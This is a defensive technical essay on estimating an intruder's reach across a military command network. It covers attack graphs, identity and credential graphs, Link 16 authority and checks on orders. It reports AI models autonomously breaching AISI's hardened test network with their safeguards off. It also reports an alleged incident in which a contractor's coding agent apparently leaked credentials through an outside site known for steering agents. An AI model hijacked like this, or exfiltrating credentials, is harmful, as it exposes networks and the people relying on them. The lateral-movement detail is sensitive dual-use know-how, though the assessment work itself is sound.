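| MulVAL's prediction | Taken over | Not taken over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 |
| Total | 40 | 159 | 199 |

The attackers compromised 8% of the machines in MulVAL's "possible" group and 29% of those in its "impossible" group. The "possible" group's 80 machines included 6 of the 40 that the attackers compromised, while 80 machines picked at random would have included about 16.

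The 74 machines that survived are weak evidence against the tool, since two days is a short time and a machine that nobody broke into may still be open to attack. The 34 that fell are much stronger evidence, because anyone who uses an attack graph to set an upper limit on an intruder's reach relies on the machines marked impossible being safe, and the attackers had compromised more than a quarter of those by Thursday noon.

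Sommestad and Sandström traced the 34 errors to two causes. In all 34 cases, the scanner had missed the weakness that the attackers used. Adding the missing entries by hand corrected only 7 of them, because MulVAL also assumed that a weakness usable from another machine gives an intruder only an ordinary user's privileges, when all of these gave full control. With both faults corrected, the tool predicted all 40. Sommestad and Sandström also tried counting a machine as "possible" if an intruder could gain any privileges on it. That caught all 40 too, but it labelled most of the surviving machines as possible.

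The attack graph's logic worked in this test, but its input was faulty, and an assessor has to rely on both. An earlier study that the two researchers cite found that scanners detect about half the weaknesses in a network. If a route needs three weaknesses, and the scanner has an even chance of finding each one independently, the full route will appear in the graph only one time in eight. The misses may not be independent, which can be worse. In this test, the attackers used one unreported weakness to take over 24 machines.

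The networks were unusual in that some machines had not been updated for a decade and simulated users opened every attachment. Both features should have made a published weakness easier to spot and use, so they do little to excuse the tool's poor performance. Scanners may well have improved since the attacks took place in 2012, but an assessor would need a newer test of the same kind to rely on that.

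### Why an average hides one node's reach

An attack graph of this kind shows only whether an intruder could reach each machine. An alternative is to give each step a probability. In *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025), Tyagi and Murugesan of the security company ColorTokens do this for ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Their method uses no list of weaknesses.

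They assign each type of connection a "pivot potential", the chance that an intruder who uses it gains control of the machine at the other end. Remote login has a high value, and a connection that only carries database queries has a low one. If two types of connection with values of 0.5 and 0.2 join the same machines, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. Repeated multiplication along the links then fills a table *P*, in which the entry *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that an intruder who starts at machine *i* takes over machine *j*. For a network of *n* machines, their blast-radius estimate is the average of every entry:

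$$\text{BRE}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}P_{ij}\times 100\%$$

One measure is how much of the network an intruder would take on average if every machine were equally likely to be the starting point. A company can use it to compare two layouts of its network, but an assessor can't use it to find the reach of one particular node.

Take ten nodes. Nine can reach only themselves, and the tenth can reach all ten. Each of the nine contributes a single 1 to the table, and the tenth contributes ten:

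$$\text{BRE}=\frac{9\times 1+1\times 10}{100}=19\%$$

The tenth node can reach 100% of the network. The gap between the estimate and that node's reach widens as the network grows. With 1,000 nodes, one of which reaches everything, the estimate falls to 0.2%. In a military network, a planning agent is very likely to be the node that reaches everything, because it has many connections.

The remedy is to read the node's own row of the table. For command reach, each entry in the row also needs multiplying by the number of units that the machine controls. With *c* for the compromised node and *m*ⱼ for the units under machine *j*, the expected number of units within the intruder's grasp is

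$$E(c)=\sum_{j}P_{cj}\,m_j$$

The agent's row can overstate the intruder's reach. In Tyagi and Murugesan's method, the first link always counts as certain, and each further round of the calculation adds the old routes again along with the new ones. If the link from the data layer to the air control station has a pivot potential of 0.2, the agent's entry for the station is 0.2 after one round, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three, though no new route has appeared. With enough rounds it approaches 1. A safer calculation is to decide at random, once for each link, whether the intruder gets through, count the units the intruder then holds, and repeat this thousands of times. This shows the spread of outcomes as well as the average, and it lets the assessor make several links fail together when they share a cause, such as one stolen password that works on several machines.

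### Intruders who find new weaknesses

An attack graph contains only published weaknesses that a scanner can recognise, but a capable attacker also finds new ones. Until recently, few attackers had the skill or patience to do this across a whole network, so an assessor could reasonably treat new weaknesses as a problem for only the most sensitive systems.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published evidence against this. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on tests in an imitation company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs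 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The first model to complete AISI's earlier test, on a small, weakly defended network, did so only in April.

The conditions were easier than those of a defended military network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

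- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, entirely on the company's own premises, and had no real users.
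- The goal was narrow: administrator control of one part of the network.
- A mistake in a router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

AISI noted that the models could get better results with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding them. The network may also have been harder to attack because it lacked the old, half-forgotten systems that most organisations have. Stanton's remarks suggest the Pentagon has many of them.

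The router mistake opened a route into the network that its builders did not know about, even though a security company had helped them and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Any attack graph drawn from that design would have left the route out, however complete its list of weaknesses.

Zero Energy is a single network, but other tests support the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes trials in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the hardest category. In the same DefenseScoop report, Stanton said that the number of previously unknown flaws had risen tenfold and that attackers with AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious intrusion. Security teams that fix only critical weaknesses, which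 he described as the older practice, would leave those minor flaws unfixed.

For the 40-unit force, the assessor can allow for this by estimating how far the intruder would get with one, then two, then three new weaknesses, in addition to the known ones in the tasking server and the fires system.

| New weaknesses the intruder finds | Best use of them | Intrusion reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 14 of 40 |
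| 1 | Naval system (only while its link is open) | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | Data layer, then air control station | 34 of 40 |
| 3 | All three of these | 40 of 40 |

With three new weaknesses, intrusion reach equals network reach. The figure of 14 is right if the intruder relies on published weaknesses and the scan missed nothing. If the attacker has a model like GPT-6.2 Astra and a few undisturbed days, an assessor would do better to plan for 34 or 40, unless mock attacks by human testers support a lower number. Even the figure in the first row could be too low, since an intruder with a valid account on the air control station would need only a connection to it, not a weakness there.

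## Tracing accounts, credentials and permissions

An attack graph built from known weaknesses leaves out the simplest way into a computer, which is to log in. An intruder who has a stolen password, or controls a machine where someone is logged in, can use that person's rights on other systems. The software works as designed throughout, so a scanner that looks for flaws finds nothing. The security company SpecterOps (2025) describes intruders who buy stolen credentials or steal login tokens to avoid the alerts around an organisation's most sensitive systems.

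The reach of a stolen login depends on how the network's owners have set up their accounts. According to *Securing Sideways* (2025), a stolen identity is valid anywhere in a network with no security tiers, while a tiered network blocks an ordinary user's identity from its most sensitive machines. To work out a login's reach, an assessor draws an identity graph, which maps accounts, groups, credentials and permissions to show who can act as whom, and where.

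### How one login leads to another

Most large organisations let staff log in once a day. When Alice enters her password, her computer receives a ticket that lets it request access to other systems in her name, so she doesn't have to type the password again. An intruder who takes over the computer can use the ticket too. If Alice is an administrator of a second machine, the intruder gains control of that machine and the tickets of anyone logged in there. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) named this an identity snowball attack in *Heat-ray*. They were at Microsoft and believed they were the first to measure the threat inside a large enterprise.

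Their graph has three kinds of node: machines, accounts and security groups (lists of accounts that share the same rights). A line from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can also control the second. Four kinds of line are enough:

| From | To | Reason control carries over | Lines in Heat-ray's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Account | The account's owner logged in there | 130,796 |
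| Account | Group | The account is a member | 3,695,878 |
| Account | Machine | The account has administrator rights | 309,182 |
| Group | Machine | Members have administrator rights | 380,320 |

In the paper's example, a path runs from Alice's desktop to her account, then to a project group, and then to a test computer. If an administrator removes Alice from the group, an intruder on her desktop can no longer reach the test computer by this route.

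A military assessor needs two more kinds of line. One runs from a machine to any password or key stored on it, and on to the system it unlocks. The other represents a permission narrower than administrator rights, such as permission to write tasks to a server. An intruder with that permission can't alter the server itself but can still send orders through it, so the permission counts as much as control of the server in an estimate of reach.

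An assessor computes reach here as on an attack graph, by following lines from the compromised node until there are no new nodes to find. The assessor then adds up the units under every control system reached. A program examines each line at most once, so one computer can easily handle even millions of lines.

### What Heat-ray measured

Heat-ray is a program that recommends which lines to remove from the graph. Dunagan and colleagues tested it on 8.5 days of records from March 2007 from one large, unnamed organisation. The graph had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million lines. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to, and found that an intruder starting at any one of 981 of them could take over more than 1,000 others. For confidentiality they did not publish exact counts above 1,000, so the true reach may have been much larger.

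The program looks for a small set of lines whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces. An administrator accepts or rejects each proposed removal, and the program learns from the answers which kinds of change staff can tolerate. One round cut the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453, and ten rounds cut it to 41. The ten rounds took less than three hours and produced 9,000 proposals, of which the researchers accepted 1,745.

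The most effective changes addressed mundane problems. Some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members, some automated scripts logged in to many machines with a single powerful account, and administrators used powerful accounts on ordinary computers, leaving login tickets there.

Simpler rules worked much less well. Removing administrator rights from 167 groups, chosen for having many members and rights on many machines, left 503 of the 1,000 machines dangerous. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left 776, and both rules together left more than 240. The danger comes from chains of groups and accounts, which these rules miss because they are applied to each group or account separately.

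The team calculated the 96% by removing the accepted lines from the graph, using guidelines based on its work with the organisation's administrators. Like the ransomware average, the figure describes the whole network and can hide one node's reach. The 41 machines remained dangerous because powerful administrators have to log in somewhere, and a planning agent with wide permissions could easily be among such machines.

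Heat-ray ignores the time of each login and assumes that people will return to the same machines. To check whether this exaggerated the threat, the team repeated the calculation with the assumption most favourable to defenders, that every ticket disappears as soon as its owner has logged in. From a typical machine, an intruder could still take over more than 700 others within a day and 1,000 within four days. An assessor could run the same calculation to find how many units an intruder could reach within an hour, a day or a week.

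Scans collected administrator rights only occasionally, so they could miss recent changes, and a compromised machine could have reported its own falsely. Login records were more reliable because the central identity server kept them.

### BloodHound and research on large directories

The best-known tool built on this idea is BloodHound, made by SpecterOps. It works mainly on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) explains that BloodHound models the identity snowball attack and finds the shortest path from a given starting node to the domain administrator, the account with the highest rights. A shorter path gives an intruder fewer chances to fail or be noticed. Before BloodHound, attackers relied on experience and luck to find a way through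 a network, so the tool helped them as well as defenders.

Defenders have since adopted it widely. Ngo's (2026) University of Adelaide doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, describes analysing these graphs as standard practice in industry. In a survey commissioned by the tool's maker, SpecterOps (2026), 35% of organisations said they had fully adopted a tool for managing identity attack paths, up from 21% a year earlier. Yet Ngo cites a 2025 estimate that about 70% of users in the networks it covered had at least one path to the top tier of accounts and systems. Paths may reopen whenever administrators make mistakes or log in where they shouldn't.

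Ngo's own research is about choosing the best defences, which is much harder than computing reach. He shows that the problems he studies, such as where to put decoys and which permissions to remove, are computationally intractable, so his programs for large directories find good answers without guaranteeing the best. He also treats the directory as changing by the hour. If an administrator uses a computer only occasionally, the path through it exists only during those sessions. Because some permissions are essential to people's jobs, administrators approve or reject each proposed removal in two of his methods.

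Analysts usually use BloodHound to find paths to a domain administrator account, because that account controls everything in its directory. But in a force whose control systems keep separate lists of accounts, an intruder could command 20 aircraft without access to that account. To estimate command reach, the assessor should therefore look for a path to each control system.

SpecterOps' own material gives little information about whether armed forces use BloodHound. SpecterOps (2026) describes the commercial version as authorised at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. That makes it available to federal agencies but doesn't show which military networks, if any, use it. The company also says that most agencies don't know how their accounts and permissions connect across systems. It has an interest in saying so, but two recent cases suggest that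 the military does have this problem.

### The Army memo on its battlefield prototype

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer in the US Army, signed a memo on the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, was building it under a $100 million contract with partners including the data company Palantir. Any authorised user, Chiulli wrote, could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance or need, and no log recorded what they did. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported the other findings:

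- The system hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security.
- One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that needed assessing.
- An adversary was likely enough to gain lasting, undetectable access that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

Collins (2025) reports in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that Chiulli also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

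In an identity graph, the prototype would have had a line from every account to every application. All accounts would then have the same reach, so stealing a private's login would be as useful as stealing a general's. Heat-ray drew its login lines from the identity server's records, but the prototype had no such log. Without one, an assessor can't see who uses which applications, and investigators couldn't tell which ones an intruder had opened.

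The companies and the Army disputed how much this mattered. Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had dealt with the concerns during normal development. A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of the process for sorting and fixing problems. He said the Army and its vendors had fixed many within days or weeks, and he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. The memo describes an early prototype, and security reviews are meant to find such flaws, but soldiers were already using the system in live-fire exercises. Anduril wrote that month that crews had fired 26 howitzer missions with it at Fort Carson.

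The programme has grown quickly since. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for its two test divisions, with Palantir as a partner (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). The prototype phase ended in July. III Armored Corps began receiving the radio and computing layers in September, replacing a network that dates from 2004, and I Corps was due to receive all four layers, starting with software in October (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

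Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Code scans don't reveal when a sound application is open to too many people. Commanders had the login redesigned because soldiers in moving vehicles had to type long passwords with gloves on. Soldiers now log in once, while further checks run in the background. This is sensible in combat, but it makes each login more useful to a thief, so the assessor needs to know which applications one login opens.

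### The contractor's agent on a Pentagon network

On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor for the consulting company Accenture had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account on Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds unclassified information that officials must review before release. It runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, which connects to the internet behind heavy security.

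According to WIRED's sources, the contractor gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The login gave the agent administrator access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent ran on the network for two months and, while using the internet, appears to have sent login details, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site, but reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged it as high risk because a flaw there could let hackers steer AI coding agents into stealing credentials. One source called the incident "100 percent a national security threat". Contractors must report security incidents within 72 hours, but the sources said that Accenture did not at first report this one to the government.

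An Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. Accenture did not say who investigated. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the status of its networks. The story rests on anonymous sources, and Constantin's outlet had not verified it independently, so an assessor can use the case as an example of what to look for but not to estimate how often it happens.

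If the sources are right, the directory would have listed an ordinary contractor's account but no agent. The graph would have shown correctly what that account could reach, but it would have missed two new ways in. One was a personal account on a commercial service that the Pentagon did not manage. The other was the outside website, since anyone who obtained the passwords there could use them. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the system could give orders to military units.

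### AI agents as account holders

Organisations already have many accounts that belong to programs, called service accounts. A backup program or web server typically uses one to log in to other machines. SpecterOps says such non-human accounts now outnumber human ones. Its *Trends in Identity APM 2026* (2026) cites research by Entro Labs that 97% of them have more privileges than they need, and that more than 5.5% of those on Amazon's cloud service are full administrators. SpecterOps sells tools for this problem, and what counts as excessive is partly a judgement. But excess privileges are plausibly common, because staff complain at once when a program has too few rights and rarely notice when it has too many.

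An AI agent may have no account of its own. It often runs with the rights of the person who started it, according to interviews with ten AI governance specialists in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026). An intruder who takes over such an agent can do everything that person can do. Sharing an agent can also pass these rights to colleagues. One healthcare specialist described a person with access to patient records who creates an agent and shares it with someone who has no such access. The second person can then get the records by asking the agent. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and ten interviews can't establish how common the practice is.

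In the graph, the assessor should draw a line from the agent to the account it runs under, and a line to the agent from every person or program that can instruct it. If a senior officer at the imagined force's air control station starts a copy of the planning agent under her own login, the copy gains her rights over 20 crewed aircraft, and so does any junior planner who can steer it. The directory's lists of members and permissions don't change.

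Agents also hold their access for longer. A person's ticket is removed when they log out, which limits how long an intruder can use it. An agent that works day and night needs a token (data that proves its identity to other systems) that stays valid throughout, so the line from its machine to its account never disappears. Anyone who copies the token can usually use it from elsewhere until it expires or an administrator cancels it. If that happens, somebody has to find and replace every token and password the agent held, as well as switching the agent off.

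### Joining the two graphs

In the 40-unit force, the planning agent has permission to write tasks to the tasking server, which controls 4 uncrewed aircraft. It is also an administrator of the data layer, which stores credentials for the air control station so that the two systems can exchange data. An intruder who controls the agent can therefore read those credentials and log in to the station, which controls 20 crewed aircraft. From the agent, the intruder can reach 4 + 20 = 24 units, or 60% of the force, without exploiting any software flaw.

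The attack graph gave 14 units, through known weaknesses in the tasking server and the fires system. An assessor with both results might merge the two lists. The tasking server is on both, so merging adds only the fires system's 10 missile batteries to the 24, for a total of 34.

That total is still too low. The naval system has no known weakness and the agent has no credentials for it, so neither list includes its 6 ships. But an intruder can take over the fires system through its weakness and use credentials stored there to log in to the naval system. This path combines a link from the graph of weaknesses with one from the graph of credentials.

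To find such paths, the assessor adds a rule about credentials to the two rules that generated the attack graph. With *k* for any credential,

$$\text{controls}(h_1)\wedge\text{holds}(h_1,k)\wedge\text{opens}(k,h_2)\wedge\text{allowed}(h_1,h_2)\Rightarrow\text{controls}(h_2)$$

In words, an intruder who controls a machine that holds a credential can take over any system which that credential opens, provided the network lets the two connect. The agent's own login to the data layer counts as a credential that the agent's machine holds. Applying all three rules until nothing new follows gives every unit in the force:

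| Method | Uncrewed aircraft | Crewed aircraft | Missile batteries | Ships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses only | 4 | – | 10 | – | 14 |
| Accounts only | 4 | 20 | – | – | 24 |
| The two lists merged | 4 | 20 | 10 | – | 34 |
| The two graphs joined | 4 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 40 |

The rule for the assessor is to join the graphs first and then count. If *A* is the set of lines in the attack graph and *I* the set in the identity graph, then

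$$\text{Reach}(A)\cup\text{Reach}(I)\subseteq\text{Reach}(A\cup I)$$

Every path in either graph is also a path in the joined graph, so joining the graphs can never lower the count. It can raise the count because a path may switch between the two kinds of line any number of times. Searching each graph separately and merging the lists afterwards misses every path that switches.

An intruder who exploits only weaknesses must discover three new ones to reach all 40 units. An intruder who uses stored credentials doesn't have to discover any, so attackers with far less skill could reach the whole force. Outside the two hours a day when the naval link is open, either intruder can reach only 34 units unless already inside the naval system.

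Finding the credentials is the hard part. Heat-ray's four kinds of line don't include stored passwords or keys, and a directory doesn't record that an engineer once saved a naval login in a settings file on the fires system. The assessor has to ask the owners of each control system how it logs in to the others, and search the machines for logins the owners have forgotten. If nobody searches the fires system, even the joined graph will give 34.

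## Finding out which units would obey: command authority and Link 16

An intruder who starts at the planning agent and uses stored credentials could take over the systems that control all 40 units, but the units might not obey. A pilot who receives an odd instruction can query it or refuse. A missile crew may need a second officer's agreement before it fires, while an uncrewed aircraft may fly to the coordinates in the message without any further check. To estimate direct command reach, an assessor has to find out what each unit checks before it acts.

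### Who may give a unit orders

US joint doctrine, the common rules for operations that involve more than one armed service, divides the right to give orders into several kinds of authority:

| Authority | What the holder may do | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant command | Organise and employ forces, assign tasks, direct training and logistics | Only the head of a major command, such as the one for Europe |
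| Operational control | Organise forces, assign tasks, set objectives | The same commander, or a subordinate who receives it by delegation |
| Tactical control | Direct the movements a particular mission needs | Commanders at any level |
| Support | Call on another command for help, such as refuelling or artillery fire | A commander whom a shared superior has told the other command to help |

A commander cannot delegate the authority in the first row, according to the encyclopedia entry *Combatant command*. Tactical control is much narrower. *Joint Staff Organization* describes it as "detailed and, usually, local direction and control of movements or maneuvers", with no authority over supply or personnel. Administrative control covers those matters but gives no right to send anyone on a mission.

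A unit can answer to several authorities at once. A fighter squadron might get its spare parts from its home wing, its missions from a task force, and its headings in the air from a controller aboard a radar aircraft. The controller's authority may last only while the fighters are in that controller's area. Joint Staff J7, the branch of the US Joint Staff that covers training, advises task forces to set up clear command relationships that don't depend solely on personal ones, since forces rotate in and out. An assessor would also want these relationships in writing, because an informal arrangement between two colonels won't appear on any chart.

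The right to approve the use of a weapon, called release authority, is usually separate from the right to move the unit that carries it. Commanders may hold release authority at a higher level, so a colonel might be able to send a battery to a new site but need a general's approval before it fires.

Air-defence crews also work under a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" they fire only in self-defence or on a formal order, under "weapons tight" only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they haven't identified as friendly. An order to change the status affects how much every crew checks before firing from then on, even though it moves no unit. The assessor should record who can give that order and how crews confirm it.

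Procedures for confirming orders differ in what they prove. When a pilot reads an order back, the controller can catch a garbled number, but the pilot doesn't learn who is speaking. When the sender must answer a challenge from a current code list, a correct answer shows that the sender has the list. If an officer calls headquarters on a separate line and asks for a person by name, that person also has to approve the order, and a compromised computer can't easily supply that approval.

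### Drawing the authority graph

An authority graph has a line from each person or system that can give orders to each unit that would act on them. Each line needs four labels: the kind of authority, the orders it covers, the hours when it applies, and the checks the recipient makes before acting. The first three are mostly in the operation's written orders. To learn the checks, the assessor has to talk to crews and watch them work, because people under time pressure skip steps in the manual.

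The graph should include any sender a unit would obey, even one with no right to give it orders. In the 40-unit force, the planning agent has no command authority over anyone, so a chart based on doctrine alone would show no lines from it. But the software on the four uncrewed aircraft checks only that a task comes from the tasking server in the right format, and the agent has permission to write tasks to that server. The graph should therefore have a line from the agent to each of these aircraft, labelled "no authority, would obey".

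The rule for direct command reach can be written as

$$R_{\text{dir}}(c)=\{u\in F : c \text{ can get some order } o \text{ to } u \text{ with } K(u,o)\subseteq S(c)\}$$

Here *K(u,o)* is the set of checks that unit *u* makes before acting on order *o*, and *S(c)* is the set of checks that the compromised node *c* can pass without another person's approval. If a unit makes no checks, *K* is empty and the unit will act on any order it receives. *S(c)* never includes a check that consists of another person's judgement.

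A unit belongs in the set if it would obey even one type of order from the compromised system. For example, a battery that needs approval to fire but moves to a new site on an unconfirmed message is within direct reach for movement but not for firing. An assessor who cares about the difference should work out the set separately for each type of order.

A check protects against a compromised node only if it happens somewhere that node can't control. Suppose a second officer approves each firing order by ticking a box in the fires system, and the launchers rely on that system's record of the approval. An intruder who has taken over the fires system can falsify the record, so the approval no longer protects the launchers. If the officer speaks to the battery's crew directly, the approval still works.

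The assessor should also note which nodes can hand units over to a new controller. Such a node can change the graph, so its reach may include units it has no line to at the start.

### How Link 16 carries orders

Many orders of this kind travel over Link 16, a radio network on which the aircraft, ships and ground units of the US, NATO and other allies exchange information in fixed message formats. Public guides to how it works include the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), which uses an older American name for the network, and Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014). Northrop Grumman, which sells data-link products, expected nearly 5,000 platforms to have Link 16 by 2015.

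Participants share the network by taking turns. Their terminals divide each second into 128 time slots of 7.8125 milliseconds, so a 12-second frame contains 1,536 slots. Planners allocate slots before the operation, and a terminal listens whenever it is not sending. The network does not depend on a central station, so it survives the loss of any one member. For the same reason, no station checks an order on its way, and any checking is left to the recipient.

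Planners divide the slots into groups by function, such as surveillance, air control and voice, and a platform joins only the groups it needs. For air control, each controlling unit shares a net (a subset of slots with its own pattern of radio frequencies) with the fighters it directs. The controlling unit sends them missions and headings on some slots, and they use others to report what their sensors have found.

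Link 16 distinguishes controlling participants, such as radar aircraft and ships that direct others, from non-controlling ones, such as fighters. Each participant has a five-digit number whose digits run from 0 to 7. Under the rules that the Air Land Sea Application Center describes, controlling participants always have numbers below 00177 and non-controlling ones have numbers from 00200 to 77776, which allows for 126 controlling participants and 32,639 non-controlling ones. A recipient can tell from the number what role the sender is supposed to have.

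The messages come in numbered families. These matter most for command reach:

| Family | What the messages carry | Who or what responds |
|---|---|---|
| J3 | Tracks, meaning the position and movement of an aircraft, ship, vehicle or other object | Crews and commanders, who decide what to do about the object |
| J9 | Alert states, weapons orders, directions to engage | Weapon crews and their headquarters |
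| J10.3 | Handover of an aircraft, remotely piloted vehicle or missile | The old and new controlling units |
| J11 | A controller's directives to a weapon, and the weapon's replies | The weapon itself |
| J12 | Mission assignments, headings, flight paths, targets | Mostly aircraft crews |

A non-controlling participant answers a mission assignment with a Link 16 receipt/compliance reply. A crew can accept the mission or reply that it cannot comply, depending on the pilot's judgement. But some replies are automatic and show only that the message arrived, so an assessor reading message logs should not count them as a person's consent.

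In Northrop Grumman's list, controlling units send mission assignments, but non-controlling units may "optionally" send them as well. To build the authority graph, the assessor therefore has to find out whose assignments each type of aircraft accepts. The list also includes the J11 family of messages to weapons, which are new since the 2000 guide. They matter for the graph because a weapon that takes directions in flight has no crew to question an order.

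### What a shared key proves

Link 16 terminals encrypt both the message and the radio signal that carries it. Two units can exchange messages only if they hold the same keys for each. A message that decrypts properly must therefore have come from someone with those keys, but successful decryption alone doesn't show which keyholder sent it or whether they were entitled to give the order.

How much this matters depends on how many units share the same keys. In an air-control example from the Air Land Sea Application Center, an aircraft carrier, two radar aircraft and 20 fighters use the same keys on three separate nets. A fourth net, with another radar aircraft and eight fighters, has a different message key. If one of the 23 participants in the larger group were compromised, the nine on the fourth net could not read anything it sent with its own keys. An assessor can use the list of key holders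 as an upper limit on how many units a compromised system could reach directly over the link. The person to ask for the list is the officer who coordinates data links in a theatre, whom the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 3115.03 Vol III* (2014) calls the joint interface control officer.

The US and its allies have since been fitting Link 16 terminals with newer encryption. This makes it harder for outsiders to read the traffic or join the network, but it doesn't limit what a member can order unless the upgrade also gives each participant its own key or makes terminals check the sender's role. Both public guides are too old to settle whether it does. Until the authority that manages the keys confirms otherwise, an assessor would do better to assume that a valid message proves only that its sender is a member of the network.

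### Spotting orders that make no sense

Even if a member's messages always count as valid, recipients can still check whether the content is plausible. Most of the public research on such checks covers related systems, such as air traffic control and the wiring inside aircraft.

*Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) simulated crowded airspace in which aircraft send one another their intentions and give way automatically. At 50 vehicles per square kilometre, aircraft that authenticated messages rejected all 166,744 spoofed ones (those sent under a false identity), while aircraft that didn't authenticate accepted 163,874. At three times the density, with several kinds of fault mixed together, the aircraft that authenticated messages rejected more than 5.1 million bad ones and accepted none.

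The simulation also illustrates how a false message, if an automatic recipient accepts it, can create a clearance that nobody gave or send two aircraft through a gap in the wrong order. A lost message only removes information. The tests used spoofed, replayed, reordered and duplicated messages, all of which authentication can catch, but false content from a genuine member of the network is harder to deal with.

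*Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (2017) deals with that problem on the data cable that connects the computers in many military aircraft. It proposes three checks in a row:

1. Does the electrical signal match the device that is supposed to be sending?
2. Did the message arrive in the usual order and at the usual time?
3. Are the values inside it normal?

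The researchers' method covered the order and timing of messages. They warned that it would probably miss a well-timed message with false data, so they added the third check.

Physical measurements can help verify some of what a participant claims. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of security for drone traffic, describes a detector that compares a drone's reported position with an estimate based on signal strength and round-trip time. It also compares what the drone reports about its surroundings with what nearby drones report, which works only if enough honest drones are nearby. Link 16 terminals already measure arrival times to work out how far away other members are, so they have some of the data for a similar check. Such a check can expose a participant that misreports its position, but not a controller that is where it claims to be and gives the wrong order.

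Detection rates in published tests look good. In one experiment on real radar data, a deep-learning detector caught 88% of the manipulations on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.59%. A detector for false messages in ADS-B, the unencrypted broadcasts in which civil aircraft report their positions, reached 99.05% with a false-alarm rate of 0.76%.

Those false-alarm rates would be too high for a busy data link. One Link 16 net has 128 time slots a second, or 460,800 an hour. If each slot carried one message and the radar detector's false-alarm rate applied to every message, staff would face about 7,300 false alarms an hour, or two every second, and would soon switch the detector off. The same detector would be usable if it checked only orders. A force that sends 200 orders a day would get about three false alarms, few enough for an officer to check each one by telephone.

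The 88% figure doesn't carry over easily to orders, because it comes from tests on manipulated radar data, where false values can clash with the values around them. An order to patrol an empty stretch of coast looks like any other patrol order, so a detector that has learned what is normal may not flag it.

A simpler rule may work better for orders. The recipient's software could use the authority graph and the day's plan to check whether the sender is the recipient's controller at that hour and whether the plan includes the mission. This gives a yes or no answer without statistics. It fails when the plan changes faster than anyone updates the software's copy, or when the compromised node is the recipient's rightful controller.

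### Where the present design holds up

The first good reason for trusting the group and leaving the rest to the crews is speed. A Link 16 slot carries 210, 420 or 840 bits of data, depending on how tightly the terminal packs them. A digital signature, which would prove which participant sent a message, commonly takes 512 bits. That is too many for the two smaller sizes and about 60% of the largest. Participants repeat position and track reports every few seconds, so signing them all would use up much of the network's capacity.

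This argument is much weaker for orders, which are rarer and matter more. A shorter code, calculated with a key that only one controller and one aircraft share, could fit into a single 70-bit data word. This would mean managing more keys, since a controller with 20 aircraft would need 20, and somebody would have to issue a new one whenever an aircraft changed controller.

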